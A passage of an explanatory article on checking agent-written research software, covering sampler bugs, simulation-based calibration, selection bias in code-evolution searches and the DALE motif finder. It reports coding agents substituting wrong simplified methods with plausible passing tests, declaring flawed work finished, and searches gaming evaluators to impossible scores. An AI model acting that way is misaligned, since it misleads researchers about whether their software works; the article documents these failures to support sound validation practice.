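If the original program estimates an average price effect of −2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.4, the new program's answer may differ by at most 0.1, or a quarter of a standard deviation. Random error will cause some of the difference. The error in a mean is about the standard deviation divided by √n, where *n* is the number of independent draws. With 400 independent draws each, two correct programs would typically differ by about 0.07 standard deviations, so they would rarely fail the check. But a real bias of 0.15 standard deviations could easily pass.

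The main test used a survey in which 332 people each made 16 choices among five options.

| Draws | Processor threads | Largest gap | Speed compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.177 | 2.31 times |
| 100,000 | 8 | 0.043 | 4.35 times |
| 200,000 | 1 | 0.237 | 2.71 times |
| 200,000 | 8 | 0.049 | 9.51 times |

The rewrite met the limit every time, although 0.237 is close to it. The single-thread gap grew in the longer run, even though random error should usually shrink. The growth may be chance. Running the original twice with different random seeds would show how large a gap chance alone produces.

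The limit also applies only to means. A sampler that estimated the mean correctly but reported half the true uncertainty would pass, and its users would trust their estimates too much.

### Added samplers that looked correct

Bai and Ho next had the agent add two samplers that the original package doesn't have. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) moves the current values like a ball rolling across a landscape whose lowest points are the most probable values, so successive draws can be far apart. The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) is a version of HMC that sets the length of each roll automatically.

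For these, they added two standard checks. Both involve running the sampler several times from different starting points. Each run is a "chain".

- **R-hat** compares the spread of all the chains together with the spread within each chain. If three chains average 0, a fourth averages 1 and each has a standard deviation of 1, R-hat is about 1.1. If all the chains agree, it is close to 1.
- **Effective sample size** is the number of independent draws that would be as informative as the sampler's draws. Successive draws tend to be similar, so 10,000 of them may be worth only 500 independent ones.

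In *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (2019), Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues recommend using the draws only if R-hat is below 1.01 and the effective sample size is above 400. They chose these limits based on experience and simulations. They also recommend computing a separate effective sample size for the tails of the posterior, because a sampler can explore the middle well and the tails badly. Bai and Ho required both effective sample sizes to be above 400.

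Both new samplers contained a serious bug, and NUTS contained a second one, yet they passed every check on simulated data from a choice model with four coefficients. For NUTS, the worst R-hat was 1.001, the smallest effective sample size was 5,123, and the largest gap from the reference sampler was 0.095 standard deviations. Both samplers also passed with eight coefficients.

The first bug became apparent when Bai and Ho tried a model for counts instead of choices. NUTS now had an R-hat of 1.018 and an effective sample size of 224. HMC's reported effective sample size was about 3.6 times the number of draws. This can happen when successive draws alternate around the average, but it is a warning sign.

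The cause was that the code used 1 divided by the variance where it needed the variance. Both samplers estimate how widely each parameter varies so that they can take steps of a suitable length. One parameter of the count model varied about nine times as widely as the others, so its steps should have been about nine times as long. Instead, they were about a ninth as long as the others', and the parameter barely moved. The other parameters jumped from one side of the posterior to the other.

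In the choice models, all the parameters vary by similar amounts, so the reciprocals were all wrong by about the same factor, and the sampler's automatic adjustment of its overall step length cancelled the error. Two more tests on the same type of model would probably have passed too. To confirm the diagnosis, Bai and Ho ran NUTS without using its estimates of the widths, and its steps became about 30 times longer.

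### Simulation-based calibration

The second bug did not affect the population means, and all the chains agreed with one another. R-hat can't detect an error present in every chain. Bai and Ho found this bug by testing the sampler on data for which they knew the answer.

It is tempting to simulate one dataset and see whether the sampler recovers the value behind it. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, explain why this is misleading. A correct 90% interval misses the true value one time in ten, so a miss proves little. A faulty sampler whose intervals are ten times too wide will almost never miss. Their method repeats the test many times:

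```
repeat 1,000 times:
    truth = a random draw from the prior
    data  = a dataset simulated with that truth
    draws = 99 posterior draws from the sampler, given only the data
    rank  = the number of draws that are below the truth

check that the ranks 0 to 99 are equally common
```

*Simulation-Based Calibration*, a chapter in the manual for the statistics program Stan, gives an example with four draws. The true value is 1.01, and the sampler returns 1.07, −0.32, −0.99 and 1.51. Two of the draws are below 1.01, so the rank is 2.

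If the sampler is correct, the ranks must be uniform. The true value is drawn from the prior and the data are simulated from it, so given the data, the true value has the posterior distribution. The sampler's 99 draws have the same distribution, so the true value is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks.

The table groups the ranks into five bins and shows roughly what to expect from 1,000 repetitions if the posterior has the usual bell shape.

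| Sampler | 0–19 | 20–39 | 40–59 | 60–79 | 80–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Draws too high by 0.25 standard deviations | 275 | 220 | 195 | 170 | 140 |
| Spread half what it should be | 335 | 115 | 100 | 115 | 335 |
| Spread twice what it should be | 50 | 260 | 380 | 260 | 50 |

Each count in the first row varies by chance by about 13, and seldom by more than 30. The bias of the sampler in the second row would therefore be visible, although it is small enough to meet Bai and Ho's limit. When the sampler's draws are too high, fewer of them fall below the true value, so low ranks become more common. The two samplers with the wrong spread would pass any comparison of means, but their ranks form a U or a hump.

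In the bayesm project, the ranks for one parameter of the choice model were tilted. This parameter describes how people's preferences vary together and isn't one of the population means. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes the histogram as sloping downward, which means the sampler's values were too high. The fault was in how NUTS constructed the rolling ball's path. After Bai and Ho fixed it, the ranks were consistent with uniformity.

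They then repeated the checks on all the corrected samplers. Every run they report met the limits for R-hat and effective sample size, and the ranks were uniform across 500 to 1,000 repetitions per model. On the count model that had failed, the worst R-hat for NUTS fell from 1.071 in a short diagnostic run to 1.001, and the largest gap was 0.10. NUTS produced 1.89 times as many effective draws per second as the reference sampler. For the eight-coefficient choice model, the ratio was 1.72 for NUTS and 1.60 for HMC.

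### What calibration can miss

A sampler that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior will also have uniform ranks, because the true parameter value comes from the prior too. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) shows how to detect this. The tester ranks the likelihood as well as the parameter. The likelihood measures how well each parameter value fits the simulated data, so if the sampler has ignored the data, the true value will tend to fit better than the sampler's draws.

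In their experiments, this took only a handful of simulations to expose a sampler that used none of the data. It also exposed one that got each parameter right separately but the relationship between them wrong. When a sampler omitted just one of 20 data points, the likelihood of the whole dataset showed only a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations, but the likelihood of the omitted point revealed the problem fairly quickly. An agent can easily make this mistake, for example by starting a loop at the second item. *GenSBI* (2026), which presents a software package for simulation-based statistics, also advises users to test separately whether the posterior is informative.

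A good result on average doesn't guarantee a good result on a particular dataset. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a variant that simulates from parameter values plausible given the data the user has collected. Neither version shows that the model describes the real world, since all the simulated data come from the model.

The method also takes a lot of computation, because a thousand repetitions mean fitting the model a thousand times before starting on the real data. But the fits can run in parallel, and Talts and colleagues say that even a few can catch gross errors.

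### HART, a faithful copy of the wrong thing

The agent's other addition to bayesm was HART, which already had a reference implementation in an existing extension of the package. HART uses decision trees to predict people's preferences from their characteristics, so it can capture patterns that a straight line would miss. Bai and Ho compared the agent's version with the original on data about 946 bank customers.

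The two sets of predictions had a correlation of 0.991, but 11 of the 14 coefficients missed the 0.25 limit, and the one of most interest was off by 1.20 standard deviations. Correlation is a poor test of agreement because it ignores shifts and changes of scale. If the original predicts 1, 2 and 3 and the rewrite predicts 3, 5 and 7, the correlation is still 1.

The main error was in the design. Tree models need "shrinkage", which pulls their estimates towards zero so that they don't fit noise. The original adjusts the amount of shrinkage for each coefficient according to its scale, but the agent had replaced this rule with one fixed number.

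Bai and Ho measured how much of the variation in preferences the model explained. The original scored 0.214. The rewrite scored 0.152 with its default shrinkage setting, 0.063 with more shrinkage and 0.272 with less. Someone could have tuned the setting until the score reached 0.214, and the rewrite would have passed the check. But the individual estimates would still have been wrong, because a single shrinkage setting cannot be right for coefficients with different scales.

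The rewrite was also 3.6 times slower than the original. It reused a bayesm routine that rebuilt a large matrix at every step. The time this took grew with the square of the number of columns, and HART used 44 columns, while the original bayesm uses only a few. After the agent's code stopped recalculating the parts that don't change, a test run took 0.56 seconds instead of 4.71, and the rewrite became 2.6 times faster than the original.

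There is less evidence for the corrected shrinkage. Li and colleagues report that changing the old fixed number no longer affects the explained variation, which shows that the code no longer depends on that number. But they don't report how many of the 14 coefficients now meet the limit.

Simulation-based calibration might not have caught HART's problem. The method tests whether a sampler is right for the model in the code by comparing it with the program that simulates the data, and HART's code contained a different model. If the agent had written both the sampler and the simulator with fixed shrinkage, they would have agreed with each other and the ranks would have been uniform.

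| Defect | Comparison of means | R-hat and effective sample size | Simulation-based calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal of the variance | Passed on choice models | Passed on choice models, failed on the count model | Bai and Ho had already found the bug |
| Wrong path in NUTS | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Fixed shrinkage in HART | Failed for 11 of 14 coefficients | Would not reveal it | Could pass if the simulator had the same flaw |

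### Realistic data

Simulated data leave out many of the problems that occur in a real laboratory. Ewels had a working test version of RustQC by the end of the first weekend, but making its output match that of the original tools took another month. He tested it on public data from several organisms and found that many unusual cases appeared only in large datasets.

With 186 million reads, RustQC took 14 minutes and 54 seconds, while the original tools' running times added up to 15 hours and 34 minutes. Running those tools in parallel would have taken less time, but still at least 9 hours and 45 minutes, because one tool alone took that long. RustQC's *AI & Provenance* warns that the program may no longer match the original tools if they change their output in a new release.

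Rustar-aligner's developers found errors when they put it into a complete analysis pipeline, where other programs use its output. The average quality of the reads appeared to have doubled, because the new program had added 33 where it shouldn't have. Sequencing files often store a quality score as a character whose code is the score plus 33. The program had also left out information that a later program needed to estimate gene activity. The comparison on 10,000 yeast reads could not have revealed the first error, because it did not include quality scores.

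An improvement can also be smaller on real data than on simulated data. Suyash Shringarpure of OpenAI had GPT-5.5 speed up hifiasm, a program that assembles a genome from overlapping DNA fragments. The new version was 25.1% faster on simulated data that he had kept out of development, but only 14.7% faster on real fragments of human chromosome 20.

The accuracy check was weaker for the human data. With simulated fragments, Shringarpure knew the true order and could require the new assembly to be as good as the old one. For the human fragments, he reports that the number of overlaps differed by 43 out of 10.77 million. Two programs can find nearly the same number of overlaps without finding the same ones, so comparing the assemblies would have been stronger evidence.

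### Tracing differences to their cause

Rustar-aligner got stuck at about 90% agreement with STAR. Several bugs affected the same reads, so correcting one made the agreement worse, and the agent then undid the correction. For example, if one bug adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3, the final score is right, and fixing either bug alone makes it wrong. An agent that accepts only changes that improve the test result will never fix both.

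The developers overcame this problem by letting the agent add diagnostic messages to both STAR and the new program. They could then follow one read through both programs and find the first step where the results differed. They also let the overall agreement fall temporarily if the step itself was now correct.

One of the bugs was a `>=` where STAR has `>`. The two differ only when a value equals the threshold, so most reads give the same result. The agent also kept copying rules from parts of STAR that apply only to long reads. Tracing exposed this mistake too, because editing those parts didn't change the results for the short reads in the test.

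An average or a wide enough tolerance would have hidden these errors, so it is worth sorting even the differences within the limit by type. If 20 reads differ and all are at the end of a chromosome, the program probably mishandles chromosome ends, but if they differ for 20 unrelated reasons, there may be little left to find.

### Errors in the checking code

Sometimes a faulty check reports an error in a correct program. HelixForge inserts known mutations into real DNA reads to create test data for programs that detect mutations. A real mutation should normally appear in reads from both strands. One of the team's audits reported that the inserted mutations were unbalanced between strands, but the imbalance came from auditing only a sample of the reads. The agents responded by changing the insertion code, which was correct.

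Small samples easily produce this kind of false alarm. If an audit keeps four reads that carry a mutation, all four will come from the same strand by chance one time in eight. At that rate, about 12 out of 100 correctly inserted mutations would look faulty.

Published checks contain errors too. Stan's manual includes an example of simulation-based calibration that should pass. Its model assumes normally distributed data, but the program printed beside it simulates data from a distribution with more extreme values. Anyone who copies the program will see a correct sampler fail. Talts and colleagues describe another common false alarm. Successive draws from most samplers are similar, which makes very low and very high ranks too common even if the sampler is correct. The tester has to keep only every tenth draw, say, so that the remaining draws are nearly independent.

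A faulty check can also pass bad code. While writing svb, a library that compresses sequencing data, Ferguson's agent repeatedly substituted simplified methods that were wrong, along with plausible-looking tests that passed. He discovered this by reading the code. A common but weak test for such a library is to compress some data, decompress them and check that they are unchanged. If the compressor and decompressor make the same mistake about the file format, this test passes but no other program can read the file. Ferguson therefore also compressed data with svb and decompressed them with an established library, and vice versa.

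A simple way to test a check is to run it on something known to be right and something known to be wrong. The HelixForge audit should have passed unedited reads from a real sequencing machine. For a rewritten program, someone can add a bug on purpose and see whether the check detects it. The tilted histogram from bayesm is valuable partly because it shows that the calibration test could fail.

### Why "done" is not evidence

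Ewels calls agents "eloquent, convincing, and confidently wrong in ways that are easy to miss" and never let the model decide whether its own output was correct. The HelixForge team likewise did not accept an agent's statement that a component was finished or that its tests had passed. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026), the company's summary of the field report, says agents often expressed confidence in work that had clear errors.

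Even an honest report can be wrong, because the agent's code and tests may share a misunderstanding, just as two programs written by the same model can. If the agent believes that one fixed shrinkage value is good enough, it will write code that uses that value, test that the code uses it, and truthfully report that the test passed. Neither the test nor the report shows whether the value was good enough.

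A second agent can help because it may not make the same mistake as the first. The MHCflurry team had Claude Code and Codex take turns writing and reviewing, and found that the two agents caught different errors. But the reviews sometimes led to unnecessary code with new bugs, and the team still needed a lot of human questioning to reach near-identical predictions. Newer models have since replaced the ones used in the projects, and Bai and Ho expect newer models to need less guidance. An agent's reports would be more reliable if it made fewer mistakes, but users would still need outside checks to know how reliable they were.

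HI.SIM shows that people can leave nearly everything to the agent when the output is easy to check exactly. Ho asked GPT-5.2 to make the program faster, and later had GPT-5.6 try again. The models removed repeated calculations and combined many small writes to disk, which cut the running time by 30.97% over four test cases. People did essentially nothing after the initial prompt, and the agent even wrote the tests. The output had to be byte-identical to the original program's, and anyone can check this by running both programs and comparing the files.

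## Measuring performance on data the search never saw

A correct program may still be no better than the one it is supposed to replace, so the two have to be compared on data. A long search complicates the comparison because the agent delivers the program that scored best out of hundreds or thousands, and the best score in a large group is partly due to luck.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

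Suppose a search produces 1,000 cell counters that are equally good. Each finds 90% of cells in the long run, and chance decides which cells it misses. The evaluator tests every counter on 900 cells. A score then has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 900), or 0.01, so most scores fall between 0.88 and 0.92. With 1,000 counters, though, a few will be luckier than that, and the search returns the luckiest. Its expected lead over the average depends on the number of candidates:

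| Equally good candidates | Winner's lead, in standard errors | Winner's lead if the standard error is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.039 |

The winning counter seems to find about 93.2% of cells on the images used in the search, but it finds only 90% on new images. A longer search increases this overestimate, though only slowly. Using four times as many cells halves it.

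Real candidates differ in quality, so a winner is usually both good and lucky. Suppose true quality varies among the candidates with a standard deviation of *s*, each score has a standard error of *e*, and both have the usual bell shape. Then

```
real share of the winner's lead = s² / (s² + e²)
```

If *s* and *e* are both 0.01, the highest score among 1,000 candidates is about 0.046 above the average, and half of that lead is real. Picking the top scorer is still sensible, but its score overstates how well it will do.

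*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) reports this problem in small programs that question a language model several times and combine its answers. Three search methods each picked the program that did best on a 2024 mathematics contest. On the 2025 contest, the accuracy of all three programs fell by more than 10 percentage points. Hand-written programs that take a majority vote fell by only about 5 points, so harder questions probably explain about half the drop. The rest looks like luck, because the searches had asked each question only three times, and the chosen programs' 2024 scores also fell when the researchers asked those questions ten times. Their figures for a majority-vote program imply a standard error of about 2 points when each question is asked three times. With that error, the best of 50 equally good programs would score about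 5 points too high by chance, which is roughly the rest of the drop.

### Separate data for searching, choosing and testing

The remedy is to split the data into three parts before the search begins.

| Data | Who sees the scores | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Search data | The agent, after every candidate | Improving the program |
| Selection data | The researchers, after the search | Choosing among the finalists |
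| Test data | The researchers, once | Estimating how good the chosen program is |

Two parts, one for the search and one for selection, are not enough, because the finalist that scores best on the selection data probably does so partly by luck. Among 20 equally good finalists, the best score will be almost two standard errors too high on average. A third part that neither step used is needed to measure the winner's performance. ERA's single-cell study had all three parts.

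To select the best candidate, Gideoni and colleagues suggest testing every candidate briefly, then re-testing the top fifth with many more repetitions. They estimate that this takes half the resources needed to test every candidate thoroughly.

A rising score during a search is weak evidence that the program will do better on new data. *EliteTable* (2026) points out that if a search always keeps its best program, the best search score cannot fall, even if performance on new data gets worse. Its searches produced control programs for six simulated tasks, and the experimenters scored held-out episodes only after each search had ended. Between the first generation and the tenth, the best programs' typical search score rose on five tasks. On one of the six, swinging up a two-part pendulum, the typical change on held-out episodes was negative.

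Test data also become selection data if a researcher looks at the test score, changes the program and tests again. In the example above, after ten such rounds with equally good versions, the best score is already 0.015 too high. A team can limit this error by deciding in advance how many times it will use the test set, giving the data to someone outside the project, and reporting every use. After a substantial change, the team needs new test data.

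Public leaderboards have the same problem on a larger scale, because hundreds of teams share one test set. *Accounting for multiplicity in machine learning benchmark performance* (2023) shows that the top score is a biased estimate of the best performance available. It describes a health provider that will pay for a pilot once some method classifies 80% of tumours correctly. Suppose 100 teams each have a method that is right 78% of the time, and the test contains 1,000 tumours. If the teams' errors are unrelated, the best of them will score about 81%, and the provider will pilot a method that doesn't meet its 80% requirement.

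*Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (2026) proposes checking for overfitting during the search. A separate validation tool would detect when algorithms begin to fit the evaluator, so that the search stops refining them. This could save a lot of wasted effort. But the tool would also help select which programs survive, so the team would still need untouched data for a final test.

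### New examples and new kinds of data

Held-out data can be new in different ways. If a cell counter was developed on fifty images, testing it on fifty more from the same microscope can show whether it overfitted the first fifty, but not how well it will work in another laboratory.

In *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026), agents wrote signal-processing programs with and without access to the evaluator's code, which contained the test cases. Access raised scores on those test cases by an average of 0.093, but on new types of signal and noise by only 0.009. One of the three search systems still gained 0.066 on the new types, while the other two each scored 0.020 lower with access. Access made almost no difference on a circle-packing problem. The goal there is a single arrangement, which the evaluator scores directly, so there are no unseen cases for it to fail on.

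Using more varied data in the search can help. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports an example from Cheng and colleagues' task of meeting a deadline on cheap cloud machines. When the search used a single pattern of machine availability, the resulting policy did worse on unseen workloads. Using a range of patterns reduced the problem.

A long search does not necessarily overfit. *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026) tracked held-out scores through several searches for better agents. The score on 900 held-out programming problems rose from 0.69 for the starting agent to 0.72, 0.82 and finally 0.86. Each revision addressed a whole class of failures instead of particular test cases, which would explain why the gains carried over to the held-out problems.

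### DALE, a motif finder written by an agent

*The Little Scientist*, by independent researcher Travis Smith (2026), is an unusually complete study of one agent-made method. The agent used GLM-4.7, a model from Z.ai, and had to follow the scientific method by writing a hypothesis, predicting the score, changing the code, testing it, and comparing the result with the prediction. When it got stuck, a second agent suggested a different way of looking at the problem. The whole search used about 230 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), worth a few hundred dollars.

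The result was a motif finder called DALE. It works in five steps:

1. It counts how common each DNA letter is in the data.
2. It lists every word of 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 or 17 letters, with the number of times the word occurs and the number of sequences that contain it.
3. For each length, it chooses six words as starting points. Four are the most frequent, and two have the highest value of (sequences containing the word) / √(occurrences + 1).
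4. It turns each word into a table of probabilities, with about 76% for the word's own letter at each position and 8% for each of the others. It then finds where the table fits best in each sequence and rebuilds the table from the letters there, up to 20 times.
5. It ranks the motifs by how distinctive they are and how few uninformative positions they contain, and returns the top five.

The formula in step 3 favours words that occur in many sequences over words that repeat within a sequence. A word that occurs once in each of 60 sequences scores 60/√61, or 7.7, while one that occurs four times in each of the same sequences scores only 60/√241, or 3.9. Step 4 lets DALE find motifs that vary by a letter or two.

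Listing words and refining a probability table are both standard techniques, and MEME uses the latter. Smith says that no existing tool chooses its starting words in these two ways or ranks motifs on two measures at once. If that is right, DALE recombines existing techniques and adds a few new components, but no specialist has confirmed this yet.

### DALE against STREME

The baseline was STREME, a newer program from MEME's developers. Smith ran both on 132 public datasets, each containing about 200 stretches of DNA that one protein attaches to. Each stretch had a shuffled copy with the same letters and neighbouring pairs. A good motif should match the real stretches better than the shuffled ones.

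The measure for this is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen real stretch matches the motif better than a randomly chosen shuffled one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. If three real stretches score 9, 7 and 4, and three shuffled ones score 6, 3 and 2, the real stretch scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (all except 4 against 6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

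DALE scored 0.842 and STREME 0.803. But the agent had received feedback on 15 of the 132 datasets during development, so Smith repeated the comparison without those 15. He also tested the programs on 53 datasets that used random pieces of the human genome, which are more realistic than shuffled DNA.

| Comparison | Datasets | DALE | STREME | Datasets on which DALE did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
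| Shuffled DNA, all datasets | 132 | 0.842 | 0.803 | 89 |
| Shuffled DNA, without the 15 | 117 | 0.837 | 0.797 | 79 |
| Shuffled DNA, only the 15 | 15 | 0.881 | 0.852 | 10 |
| Genomic DNA, all datasets | 53 | 0.891 | 0.863 | 36 |
| Genomic DNA, without the 15 | 38 | 0.905 | 0.881 | 26 |

DALE's margin on shuffled DNA was 0.039 with the 15 development datasets included and 0.040 without them, so it did not come merely from fitting those datasets. DALE also took only 0.3 seconds per dataset, which made it 11 times as fast as STREME.

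All 132 datasets come from one line of human leukaemia cells, so the evidence is narrower than their number might suggest. MEME also came closer to DALE's performance than STREME did. It scored 0.881 on the genomic test, 0.010 below DALE, but took about 90 seconds per dataset.

### Ten versions of the loop

Smith then investigated which parts of the procedure had produced this success. In August 2026, before collecting any data, he registered the comparisons he would make. He tested ten versions of the loop, most of them with some part of the scientific method removed. He ran each version ten times, and each run could submit 15 programs for evaluation on 15 synthetic datasets.

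For comparison, he had the same model write 88 programs, each without feedback from earlier attempts. He then drew 15 of them at random, the same number the loop evaluates, and recorded the best score. Over 5,000 such draws, the best score averaged 0.846. A loop that scores no higher than this has gained nothing from its feedback.

| Version of the loop | Average score after 15 programs | Compared with the best of 15 single attempts |
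|---|---|---|
| Minimal: the problem, the evaluator, a starting program and the last attempt | 0.890 | Better |
| Full procedure without comparing predictions with results | 0.854 | Better |
| No procedure, but with files of notes | 0.850 | Better |
| Full procedure without a record of what the agent has learned | 0.849 | Not clearly different |
| No procedure | 0.846 | Not clearly different |
| Full procedure without predictions | 0.843 | Not clearly different |
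| Full procedure, with feedback reduced to one number | 0.832 | Worse |
| No procedure, with feedback reduced to one number | 0.811 | Worse |
| Full procedure with a compulsory worksheet | 0.807 | Worse |
| Full procedure | 0.794 | Worse |

Seven of the ten versions failed to beat the single attempts. Smith had also collected 114 single attempts using the full procedure's prompt, and only the minimal loop clearly beat those. The minimal loop used about 7 million tokens per run, compared with about 15 million for fifteen single attempts. The full procedure used 111 million, mostly because the agent kept rereading its own notes.

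The agent predicted its scores poorly. Depending on the version, the actual score fell within the predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time. Most misses happened because the agent was too optimistic, and its predictions did not improve during a run. Smith had expected that removing parts of the procedure would not help, but it did. He labels this as a finding he had not planned to test.

The study covers one task and one model, with ten runs per version. Smith calculates that ten runs per version can reliably detect only differences of at least 0.063, so the order in the middle of the table means little. The comparisons with single attempts can detect smaller differences because Smith had so many single attempts.

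### Higher search scores, worse programs

The scores in that table are search scores. Smith also tested hundreds of programs from the experiment on the 53 genomic datasets, which were not used in these searches. He used a slightly different scoring rule, so these results are not comparable with DALE's 0.891.

In one run without the procedure, an early program scored 0.816 on the held-out datasets and one from the middle of the run scored 0.844. A late program scored only 0.699, although its search score of 1.019 was the highest in the ten-version experiment. An AUROC can't be above 1, so by then the search score reflected something besides good motifs. In other runs, programs with search scores of about 1.0 either scored only 0.58 to 0.60 on held-out data or found no motifs.

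The minimal loop's advantage also disappeared on the held-out data, where its best program scored 0.874, against 0.877 for the full procedure and 0.876 for the best single attempt. Among the 114 single attempts that used the full procedure's prompt, the one with the highest search score did badly on the held-out data. Drawing more attempts made this program more likely to be among them and be selected.

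The best held-out score in the study, 0.882, came from a run of CodeEvolve, an open-source program that evolves code much as AlphaEvolve does. Smith had added text to its prompt encouraging new ways of framing the problem. Two more runs with the same settings scored 0.805 and 0.702. The best run's search score was an unremarkable 0.836, so nobody would have chosen it without seeing the held-out results.

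That makes 0.882 a selected score, which tends to overstate performance. Smith calculates that if the winning program were no different from the 197 single attempts he tested, it would have had only a 0.5% chance of beating them all. That figure applies only to a program chosen before testing. Smith tested 36 programs from code-evolution runs, and if they were as good as the single attempts, the chance that one of them would come top is 36 in 233, or about 15%. To find out whether the winning program is better than DALE, someone would have to run it on other datasets.

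### Does repeated revision help?

Smith concludes that agents' research consists of "sampling, selection, and remixing" of what the model learned in training. His results support this for motif finding with GLM-4.7. Gideoni and colleagues found something similar on nine mathematical problems. With a budget of $20 per problem, taking the best of many separate attempts equalled or beat ShinkaEvolve, a more elaborate evolutionary system, on four of the nine. A simple loop that shows the model some earlier programs chosen at random did so on six.

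But revision clearly helped in another recent study. In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested search methods on 40 optimisation problems from programming contests. They gave each method 600,000 tokens per problem, about four dollars' worth of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and scored the winning programs on hidden cases. Best-of-N sampling, which never revises anything, tried 96 programs per problem. A method that made short series of revisions, starting each series from scratch, tried only 54 but scored 133 points higher. It also beat the researchers' version of ShinkaEvolve by 158 points. ShinkaEvolve tried only 27 programs per problem because its prompts include programs from its archive, which use up many tokens.

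The studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Smith's minimal loop, which shows the model little more than its last attempt, is similar to the method that won in Xu and colleagues' test, and both studies found that filling the prompt with history was expensive and didn't help. They disagree on whether the gains from revision last. In Smith's study, the gains disappeared on held-out data, perhaps because the 15 synthetic datasets were a poor substitute for real ones. In the contests, the public and hidden cases came from the same source.

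### Researchers who judge their own methods

Smith built the system that produced DALE and also ran the comparison with STREME. Developers commonly test their own methods, and this was a problem long before agents. A 2011 post on the statistics blog Simply Statistics, *The self-assessment trap*, describes a series of talks about programs that match short DNA sequences to a genome. Every speaker's table ranked the speaker's own program first and one called Bowtie second, so the post's author concluded that Bowtie was the best.

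*The self‐assessment trap* (Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky, 2011) surveyed 57 papers in which researchers assessed their own methods. Journals expected such comparisons, which made the researchers "judge, jury and executioner". None of the papers presented a method as good but not the best. Most of the papers reporting top performance used only one or two measures. When papers used more than two, most methods did not come first on all of them.

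Which program looks better can depend on the measure, as it did for DALE and STREME. Smith also compared their motifs with a database of known ones. DALE had some match for 94% of the proteins and STREME for 87%. But when he required a close match for each program's top motif, STREME succeeded for 62% and DALE for 50%. He attributes STREME's lead on the stricter test to its wider motifs.

Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, measured the size of the bias. They studied methods for cleaning up data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. In the papers that introduced them, new methods beat older ones in 18 of 19 comparisons, or 94.7%. Buchka and colleagues then looked at later papers in which other people compared the same methods while writing about a third, and so had no stake in which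 of the two won. There, the new methods still won most comparisons, but only 64.3% of them. The study recorded which method won, but not by how much.

Researchers can favor their own method without being dishonest. If it gives a terrible result, they look for a bug, but they may accept an equally bad result from a rival method. They may also try several variants and report the one that did best. An agent can try thousands of variants, so this old bias could become much larger.

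### What makes a comparison neutral

*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) examined 55 papers on classification methods. None of the 43 that introduced a new method found it worse than the existing ones. The other 12 only compared existing methods, and 5 of those found no clear winner.

Boulesteix and colleagues call a comparison neutral if it is the main purpose of the paper, the authors have no favourite among the methods, and they choose the methods, datasets and measures for good reasons. *Towards evidence-based computational statistics* adds that the authors should know all the methods about equally well, which is difficult in practice. One solution is for experts on the rival methods to write the paper together. According to *Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking*, the organisers can also invite the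 methods' developers to take part, and should name those who decline.

Even researchers who favour no particular method have to make choices that affect the result. In a thesis, Christina Sauer extended an existing benchmark and showed how easily someone could get a favourable result by varying decisions such as how to treat missing results. Researchers have even more freedom with simulated data. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) notes that statisticians who propose a method usually have to demonstrate it in a simulation study, and are under pressure to make it look as good as possible.

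### A fair test for an agent's method

The baseline should get as much effort as the new method. If an agent tunes its own program overnight, it should tune the old one for just as long on the same data. Otherwise the test may only show that tuning helps. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) found that on mathematical problems, automatically tuning the settings of one program from the middle of a search often did as well as continuing the search. Agents could make comparisons fairer, since they can do the tedious work of tuning rival methods at little expense.

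To be compared fairly, search systems also need the same prompts. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on a circle-packing problem with its usual prompt, which includes expert hints, and it found the known record in all three runs. With a plain description of the problem, it found the record in one run out of three.

Researchers should also give every system the same number of attempts and, ideally, repeat the comparison with different numbers of attempts. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three search systems 40 times each on five problems. On one of them, sending data between cloud regions cheaply, EvoX came last with a single run, with an expected score of 1.19 against 1.50 for the leader. When they kept the best of 40 runs, EvoX came first with 1.82, and the former leader scored 1.59.

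A comparison needs several datasets, and five, the typical number in the papers that Boulesteix and colleagues surveyed, may be too few. Smith's figures imply that DALE's lead over STREME varies between datasets with a standard deviation of about 0.08. With 132 datasets, the average lead of 0.039 has a standard error of 0.007, so it is very unlikely to be chance. With five, the standard error would be 0.036, almost as large as the lead. Smith also gives a 95% interval for the lead, 0.023 to 0.046, which is much more informative than the average alone.

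A report should also state how much time and computing power were needed to find the method and are needed to run it. A program that is 1% more accurate and 100 times slower may be useless to a laboratory with thousands of datasets. Users also need to know where the method fails. STREME did better than DALE on 43 of the 132 datasets. It was ahead by 0.11 for the protein BDP1 and 0.09 for CEBPG, so a biologist studying either protein should prefer STREME, regardless of the average score.

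### When the answers leak

Held-out data protect against overfitting only if no information about them reaches the agent. A careless split is one common cause of such leakage. If 100 cell images come from five slides and the researcher divides them at random, nearly every slide will have images in both the search data and the test data. The program can then learn the staining of those slides and seem to do well on images it hasn't seen. The researcher should put all the images from a slide in the same set or, better still, test on slides from another laboratory.

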